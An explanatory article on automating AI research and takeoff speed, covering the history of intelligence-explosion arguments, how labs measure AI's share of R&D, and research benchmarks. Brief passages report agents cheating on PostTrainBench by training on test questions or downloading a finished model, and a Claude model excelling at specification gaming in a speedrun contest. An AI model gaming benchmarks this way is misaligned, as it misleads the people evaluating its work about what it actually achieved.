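# Automation of AI research and the speed of AI progress that could follow

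## What automating AI research means and where the idea of a takeoff came from

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work of making better ones. That work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), runs from choosing research questions to writing code, running experiments and training models. In 2022 people did nearly all of it. Today AI systems write most of the code inside the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, and they increasingly run experiments as well. The subject attracts attention mainly because AI systems that were good enough at AI R&D could help build better successors sooner. Those successors could do the same, and advances that would otherwise take years might arrive within months. Researchers call such an acceleration an intelligence explosion. They call the period in which AI goes from roughly human level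 at research to far beyond it a takeoff. The argument over how fast a takeoff would be is much older than the systems that could bring one about, and today's disagreements still resemble the early ones.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of a vast set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and other data and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. The resulting model has broad knowledge of language, facts and code, but little skill at carrying a job through to the end. Reinforcement learning improves this skill by having the model attempt tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A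 grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Staff evaluate the model before and after each stage by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and checking for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.

Most of the labour goes into finding out how best to train a model. Nobody can work out on paper which data to keep or which practice tasks will help, so researchers try ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as the effort to get one more improvement into a core model, where a failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI sorts this work into six phases taken from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

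A researcher might suspect that a model would learn mathematics faster if its pretraining data held fewer near-duplicate pages. To test this, someone has to decide that the idea is worth the chips and time, design a fair comparison, write the filter, and train two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the original. The researcher then has to check that the difference is more than noise and persuade the team in charge of the next large model to adopt the change. Writing the filter may take an afternoon. Guessing whether a gain on a small model will survive at a thousand times the scale is much harder, and a wrong guess is expensive. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes much the same distinction between engineering and research. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research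 is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Skill at making those choices, and at knowing when to give up an approach, is called research taste.

All of this consumes compute, meaning chips and the running time on them. Developers use it mainly for experiments, for the final training runs that produce released models, and for inference, which is the running of finished models for customers and staff. The final runs get most of the public attention but a small part of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments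 at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies, and the figures measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than large training runs do, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat lower than their share of the spending.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final training runs took a tenth of the R&D budget, as they had the year before, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute. Anthropic leaned further towards R&D in 2025, spending about $4.1 billion on it and $2.7 billion on inference, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports. These sums date quickly, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according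 to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The division matters for automation because an AI system doing research needs compute both to run itself and to run its experiments, while a human researcher needs it only for the experiments.

### Degrees of automation

The filter example also illustrates different degrees of automation. With AI as a tool, the researcher asks a chatbot for a few lines of code, pastes them in and does everything else. When AI does tasks, the researcher specifies the filter and the comparison, and an agent (an AI system that can act on a computer over many steps) writes and runs the code. When AI runs a project, the researcher asks only whether removing duplicates helps with mathematics. The agent designs the experiments, fixes problems and reports the results, but a person still chooses the question and judges the answer. At the next stage, AI systems also choose all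 the questions and train the next model. Full automation means that AI does every task in AI R&D at least as well as people, so progress no longer needs human labour.

Anthropic describes its own history in this order. Its staff copied snippets out of chatbots from 2023 to 2025, then used coding agents that could write and edit whole files, and now use agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives the date of the last stage, "closing the loop", as 20XX. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

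Epoch AI has a finer scale, which breaks AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI has no part in a task at level 0 and does large portions under close direction at level 3. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person is involved. Anthropic placed 26% of its AI R&D at level 4 in August 2026 and none at level 5. So at least one leading developer is between handing AI tasks and handing it whole projects.

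However, a single level for a whole company doesn't separate how closely people supervise AI from what kind of work they have handed over to it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, arranges the work as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. An AI system might need no supervision on the lowest rung and be of little use on the highest. Full automation requires the top rung, and the report warns that signs of progress there may not appear until shortly before full automation arrives.

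One could also grade systems by how much they speed up research. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes calling a system a "3x AI" if it makes research labour three times as fast. This measure is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but it is harder to observe, because someone must estimate how fast the same people would have worked without the AI.

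"Recursive self-improvement" is used in two senses. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for any case in which AI helps to improve AI, even if people do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, it has been happening for years. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says that no such system exists yet. The stricter sense, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn, is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion. A company that reports progress towards recursive self-improvement may mean either, so it helps to check which.

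### Software progress and hardware progress

AI improves because developers get more and better chips and learn to do more with the chips they have. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines hardware progress as improvement in the quality or quantity of compute, and software progress as any improvement in the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI R&D.

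AI can help improve both hardware and software, but software improvements can feed back into AI research much faster. If an AI system helps design a better chip, a factory still has to make the chip in volume, and somebody has to build a data centre and find the electricity for it, so years can pass before the chip helps train a better AI system. If the system instead finds a way to run the same model on half the compute, the developer can use the change almost at once, and the same chips can then run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. Ord calls the time needed to go once around this feedback loop the generation time. For hardware, it depends on how long manufacturing and construction take. For software, the slowest unavoidable step seems to be the training run, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more, though developers can shorten that wait by improving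 an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Recent work therefore concentrates on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

This kind of feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But AI could supply more of the labour. Design software still needs an engineer, and engineers are scarce, whereas an AI system that can replace the engineer can run in as many copies as the compute allows. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute produces around ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day for a person. That implies 20 million researcher-days of work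 per day, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. By comparison, frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate generously assumes that AI researchers would get all the compute that now serves customers, and that a system as good as a top expert would need no more compute to run than today's models. It also doesn't address what twenty million AI researchers would do while waiting for the same chips to run their experiments. Even so, the gap between thousands and millions of researchers is so wide that it would remain large if the estimate were cut substantially. Hardware has also improved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Because software and hardware have improved together, it is hard to tell from the record how far software would have progressed on its own.

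### How the idea of a takeoff developed

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building systems than the one before.

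Good's argument is short and relies heavily on the word "unquestionably". He began with a machine that already beat people at everything, so his argument doesn't cover the years in which machines do some of the work and people do the rest. He also assumed that a better designer finds improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. That could be false. If each step up in design required ten times the ingenuity of the last, a machine twice as clever as its makers would soon be stuck. Good also didn't say how long the process would take. Later writers, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around the turn of the century, tried to describe it with equations. In their models, as Ord describes them, AI labour sped up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and the better chips in turn improved AI.

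Speed became the central issue in late 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated it on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for at the time. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought a system that was merely good enough at redesigning itself could start the process, without Good's starting point. The system might go from unremarkable to far ahead of everyone else in weeks or even hours, and he expected this to happen within one project. He often cited human evolution as evidence. Human and chimpanzee brains differ fairly little in design, but only humans have been to the Moon, so a small change in the right place can apparently have an enormous effect.

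Hanson, an economist, disputed the idea that one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. He argued that innovation consists of many small improvements, spread across many firms that trade with and copy one another, and that a capable mind depends more on a large stock of such improvements than on a few deep insights about design. He still thought progress could be very fast. Based on the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, he had estimated that another such jump could have the world economy doubling every month or even every week, but he expected the whole economy to accelerate together. The debate therefore conflated how sudden the change would be with how concentrated it would be, although a change could be sudden without being concentrated.

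Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the discussion its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He classified takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with a fast one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He proposed that the rate of improvement equals optimisation power (the effort put into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). Good had implicitly assumed that recalcitrance would not rise faster than effort. If it does, there is no explosion. Bostrom thought that effort would surge once the system itself did most of the improving, and he judged a slow takeoff the least likely of the three. But he had no way to measure either quantity, and he timed takeoff only from human-level AI, which again left out whatever weaker systems might have done to the world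 by then.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that before anyone builds an AI system with some dramatic ability, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because many people are trying and the worse version is already worth money. These weaker systems will therefore have changed the economy by the time the dramatic one arrives. Christiano also expected fewer sudden jumps in AI than in evolution, because evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, while AI developers constantly select for usefulness.

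Christiano also gave a definition of slow takeoff that observers could check. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the current growth rate of about 3% a year, output takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which no large economy has ever sustained, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. Christiano pointed out that his view implied larger effects from AI at an earlier date than the sudden view did. One weakness of the definition is that it tracks output. Regulation or inertia could keep AI out of most of the economy while progress inside a few companies ran far ahead, and world output would then reflect very little of that progress until late.

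Christiano's case was mostly verbal. Tom Davidson, at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, turned it into a quantitative model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. In the model, progress depends mainly on effective compute, which is the physical compute in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can take over more tasks, including some in hardware and software research. That research then speeds up and increases effective compute further. Automation is gradual in the model, as Christiano had predicted, but Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was only about three years.

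Much in the model depends on how much more effective compute it takes to get from 20% to 100%. If the gap is small, things go nearly as Yudkowsky imagined, and if it is large, there is time to adapt. Davidson had to guess its size. He also assumed that enough effective compute can produce any cognitive ability, and that AI progressively automates a fixed list of tasks. Later modelling, some of it by Davidson, has narrowed the question to AI R&D and to software alone. The equation behind that work comes up again in the discussion of the feedback loop.

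The fixed list has also drawn objections. Toner and colleagues collected possible courses of automation at their workshop in July 2025, including an "expanding pie", in which people keep discovering that further progress requires some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very rapid in that case, but people remain central to it. Participants also considered a course in which certain tasks can never be automated and hold back everything else, and one in which automation goes far but each round produces too little improvement to drive the next. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or an early plateau. Each camp could explain away the other's evidence, for instance by disagreeing over whether a problem was a fundamental weakness in current models or a temporary defect in their software tools.

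### What a forecaster has to find out

That stalemate is a reason to split the question up, since people who disagree about the outcome may still agree on how to measure the parts. A forecaster first needs to know how much of AI R&D has been automated, broken down by kind of work and degree of supervision. That share alone doesn't determine how much faster research goes, because the work that isn't automated still takes time. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them go ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the gain would be only fivefold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. As AI wrote more of the company's code, human review of the code became a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed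 of the whole process.

The speedup therefore has to be measured separately, both for research work and for model improvement, because researchers may get through several times more work while the models improve only a little faster than before. Good skipped the question of whether the gain compounds. An explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next one faster, even as ideas get harder to find, so a one-time doubling of a developer's speed would not be enough.

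Chan and colleagues name several limits on the process: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. They think the loop could overcome these frictions but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. When a limit takes effect matters considerably to people living through the process, because an early limit could prevent an explosion, while a later one might only end an explosion already under way.

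## Counting how much of AI research is done by AI

Any figure for AI's share of AI R&D depends on how one divides the work into tasks, measures what AI did in each, and weights each task in the total. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its R&D work in August, and in October that Claude had written over 90% of its code in September. Both figures can be true because they measure different things.

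### Dividing the work into tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from a list of the tasks in a job. The standard American database covers about 1,000 jobs, but its entries are too broad for this purpose. One of the tasks it gives for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), named after that database, proposes a narrower list built on the six phases that OpenAI later borrowed:

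- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training runs, tests, hardware and the serving of finished models.
- Analyse: the results of experiments, the behaviour of models and other people's work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback and decisions.

Each phase has subcategories, which contain the individual tasks. Running, for example, covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping released models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two when AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It divided work that requires research taste more finely because people disagree most about whether AI can do that work.

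The next step is to rate AI's part in each task on the scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, people occasionally use AI for convenience, to look something up or polish a text. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person still does most of it and reviews everything. AI gets a 4 for building the duplicate-page filter if an agent writes it from a one-sentence request, and a 0 for the decision to run the experiment if the researcher thought of it alone. Epoch AI's staff assigned their first ratings by judgement and call them quite subjective. A company could get better ratings from surveys of its researchers or logs of what they ask agents to do.

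Such a list also goes out of date. AI systems doing research might not need to write each other summary memos, in which case nobody will automate that task and its score will mean nothing. If AI systems find ways of making progress that don't resemble human research, a list based on human research will miss them.

### Lines of code

Code is the easiest thing to count, because the software that stores it already records who made each change. Anthropic counts merged code, meaning changes accepted into its shared codebase. Claude's share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. It had passed 80% by May 2026 and, according to Anthropic's October securities filing, 90% by September. Some of that last increase may reflect a broader definition of code, because the filing's term, "code contributions", could cover more than production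 code. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported earlier in the year that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's production code, but over 90% if scripts and experimental code were included.

The share of code written by AI has also risen at Google. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI writes 50% of new code. By October, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

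Counting lines of code gives a thousand lines of routine tests a thousand times the weight of a single line that changes how fast a model learns. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. The share of code written by AI also doesn't show where the ideas came from or how much help the AI needed. In Google DeepMind's October figures, AI wrote most of the code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so AI handled only about an eighth of them independently. DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

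### Agent working time and tokens

OpenAI compares how long the agents in its research organisation run with how long the people there work. Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer hours than the people worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the hours of subagents that other agents start.

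That ratio measures effort, so an agent that works all night on a program adds the same number of hours whether or not it fixes the program. A new model that did the same work in half the time would lower the ratio. The average probably also overstates what a typical researcher does. In August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so the heaviest users presumably account for much of the total.

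Anthropic's comparable figure is about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they would supply 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays a day. Anthropic would then need about 29,000 researchers and engineers to match OpenAI's ratio, but frontier developers employ thousands. Anthropic's staff may rely on agents much more heavily than OpenAI's, or the two companies may count differently, for instance in how they treat an agent waiting for a training run to finish. It is hard to tell without a shared definition.

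For a finer breakdown, OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch AI's phases and found that research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote.

That last result shows how agents divide their effort, but not what share of OpenAI's planning they do, because the total contains only the agents' output. Planning also takes few words. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the code for the project may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction of the tokens even if AI did all of it. OpenAI says plainly that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is better evidence that people still do the planning.

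OpenAI has evidence about technical help that doesn't depend on token counts. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for support, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone instead. For this task, at least, agents seem to be replacing human work as well as adding to it.

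### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest to the method Epoch AI proposed. The company built an R&D Automation Index, which rates its R&D tasks on Epoch AI's scale. The index's headline figure, 26% for August 2026, is the share of work at level 4 ("leads").

Sources differ slightly on the starting share. Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give less than 1% in February. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* gives 1% in March, as do Chan and colleagues in their paper on the intelligence explosion. These figures are compatible if the share reached 1% in March. Either way, it rose from 1% or less to about a quarter in roughly half a year.

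Anthropic also reported that AI "collaborates" or better on more than 90% of the work. This includes the 26% that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so roughly two-thirds of the work was at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.

The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. Mint reports that the company based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and documents. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today. A model might rate work like its own too highly. The records could also skew the result, since agents log nearly everything they do, while two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave no record of it. If a company switches to a newer model for the ratings, the index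 can change even if the work doesn't.

A company can test for some of this by having people rate a sample without seeing the model's scores, or by running the new rater over old records. In a separate study, Anthropic had a model classify what happened in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and compared the results with telemetry, the data that software records automatically. Telemetry can confirm that an agent edited a file, but it is harder to use it to check whether the agent or the person was leading.

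Anthropic's 26% and the figure of about 12% for code changes at DeepMind that needed no steering measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic is twice as far along. At level 4, a person still supervises and corrects the AI's course, so a code change that Claude "led" at Anthropic with one correction would belong to the 88% at DeepMind. Anthropic's figure also covers all R&D, while DeepMind's covers only code. The two companies could be working in much the same way.

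OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern also doesn't establish what share of the work AI does. The company defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, but sets no threshold for how often it must succeed or how much direction it may need. In other OpenAI data, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them, and success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, so "intern" is a reasonable name for such a system.

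### One week counted three ways

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on the duplicate-page experiment with the help of agents. The same experiment would have taken 76 hours without AI. The agents also build a dashboard to display the results, which nobody would have paid a person to make. Afterward, the researcher divides 100 points among the tasks according to how much each mattered to the result.

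| Task | Lines by AI | Lines by the researcher | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question and design the test | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 50 |
| Write the filter and training code | 1,800 | 100 | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Run and watch the experiments | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Analyse the results | 200 | 100 | 20 | 16 | 30 |
| Build the dashboard | 2,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

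AI wrote 4,800 of the 5,000 lines, or 96%. It saved 36 of the 76 hours, or 47%. The share by importance is the fraction of time AI saved on each task, multiplied by the task's points and added up across tasks. Choosing the question contributes nothing. Writing the code and running the experiments contribute 8 points each (80% of 10), and the analysis contributes 6 (20% of 30), for a total of 22%.

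The last figure is probably closest to what a forecaster wants, but it is also the easiest to dispute. A colleague who thought the code and the runs were worth 30 points each, and the other two research tasks 20 each, would get 52% from the same week. If the agents ran for 124 hours, mostly watching the experiments overnight, the week would also match OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. That ratio would be the same whichever percentage one preferred.

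### Work that exists because AI is cheap

The dashboard accounts for more than half of the code in the example but none of the time saved. If AI were also credited with the 24 hours a person would have taken to build it, AI's share by time would rise to 60 hours out of 100, although the research went no faster.

Real cases are less clear-cut, because the extra work is often worth something. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so counting it as four years of saved labour would be misleading, but so would leaving it out, since the errors did go away. OpenAI says its customers also now do work that used to take too much of a specialist's time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic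 employees 4x more productive* emphasizes that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

That seems too strong, since a company could keep the list of tasks fixed and measure each year how much of that work AI does. Economists similarly track the price of an unchanging basket of goods. A fixed list would leave out the dashboard, but it would also miss any new task that turned out to be essential, so it works best alongside one that is updated as the work changes.

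*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends combining several measures because none tracks automation perfectly. These include the split of R&D spending between people and capital, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and how researchers spend their time. Time records are promising because agents can't inflate them by producing more output. They should also show where people are still needed, since OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. In the invented week, choosing the question, designing the test and analysing the results take 32 of the researcher's 40 hours, compared with 36 of 76 without AI.

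## Testing whether AI can do research without people

Company records show people and AI working together, so they rarely show what the AI could have done alone. In a test, the tester controls how much help the AI gets. Some tests give the AI an exact task and use a program to check its answer, while others give it only a question and have a specialist judge the result. Tests that specify more in advance are easier to score but cover less of a researcher's job.

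| Kind of test | What people supply | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Timed tasks | The task, the tools and an automatic check | The AI can finish well-specified work of a given length |
| Research engineering benchmarks | A number to improve, with limits on time and compute | The AI can find improvements by trial and measurement |
| Next-step tests | A real project, stopped partway | The AI can make a single research decision well |
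| Scored projects | A question and a scoring rule | The AI can think up experiments and pursue the promising ones |
| Expert-judged projects | A question | The AI can produce a finding that specialists accept |

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. This length indicates the task's difficulty, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

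METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is

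P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The model then has a 50% chance on a 16-hour task, 80% on a 4-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. The 50% doesn't mean that every task is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

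*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively. With the old tasks, the two recent doubling times had been 165 and 109 days, so forecasts based on the trend also depend on METR's choice of tasks.

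METR has had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the latest models fail few of METR's. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. It calls any result above 16 hours unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate, since a single human attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a week.

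In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new METR suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. But the one-week figure is partly a guess, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

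Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unrealistic, and the group of people it timed too small and unrepresentative, for the chart to show much about whether AI can replace human workers. A program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also notes that in the original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR concedes much of this. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the estimates in hours, since every model faces the same artificial conditions.

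Results from real work show how much those conditions matter. OpenAI reported in November that the share of research tasks its agents completed without help had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures, with each placed at the middle of its range, crosses 50% at a little over two hours, compared with about forty hours on METR's tasks. Some of that gap arises because METR times newcomers, and a specialist may need only a tenth as long.

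The same rough curve crosses 80% at about 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam reaches a similar figure for OpenAI after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and gets about nine minutes from Google's data. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long as these two figures. On real tasks, success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, which suggests that agents often fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing background. The improvement since March may not be entirely due to the models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

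### Research engineering benchmarks

In a research engineering benchmark, an agent must find a way to improve a given metric. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, was an early comparison of agents and human specialists on such work. It has seven tasks, and 61 specialists made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a two-hour budget, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the specialists. With eight hours, the specialists were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents tried things quickly but improved little with extra time.

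PostTrainBench, released in March 2026, is closer to the work of building a model. An agent has ten hours on one high-end chip to improve a small pretrained model's score on a particular test, and it must find its own data and methods. In the first results, the best agent averaged 23%, while the versions released by the models' developers averaged 51%. But on one test of using software functions, an agent raised a model to 89%, against 67% for the developer's version. Each side had an advantage in these comparisons, because the developers had far more compute, while the agents could aim at a single test instead of building a general assistant. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model.

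The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has since done this kind of work outside the benchmark, post-training a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly underspecified prompt. Agents have also become good at repeating other people's research. On CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

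Anthropic runs one such test on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

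These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, as Anthropic says, so they are not a reason to expect real training runs to go 52 times faster. They also don't show how far a person could get in a week. RE-Bench suggests that people keep gaining from extra time, although the agents in that study are now two years old. The comparison between Claude models is more informative, because the result rose seventeenfold in a year while the starting code and the checks stayed the same.

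An agent can also exploit a well-defined score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on one chip as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 was best at both the task and specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Anyone who uses such a score has to check how the agent got it.

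A good result on these benchmarks shows that an agent can change something, measure the effect and try again, which is how researchers spend much of their week. But a person has already decided which measure is worth improving, and in ordinary research that decision can be the hard part.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to test such decisions one at a time. It searched real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took what proved to be a detour. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

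Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher went wrong, and almost any sensible alternative may look good compared with a known mistake. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

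If a model wins 64% of the time when the researcher has gone astray and 20% when the researcher is doing well, it wins more than half the time overall only if researchers go astray at more than roughly two-thirds of their decisions. Good researchers presumably go astray less often than that. So Mythos Preview would have made a poor replacement for the researcher, but it might have been useful as a second opinion if someone could tell when to follow it. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, because the later model was tested on the same decisions.

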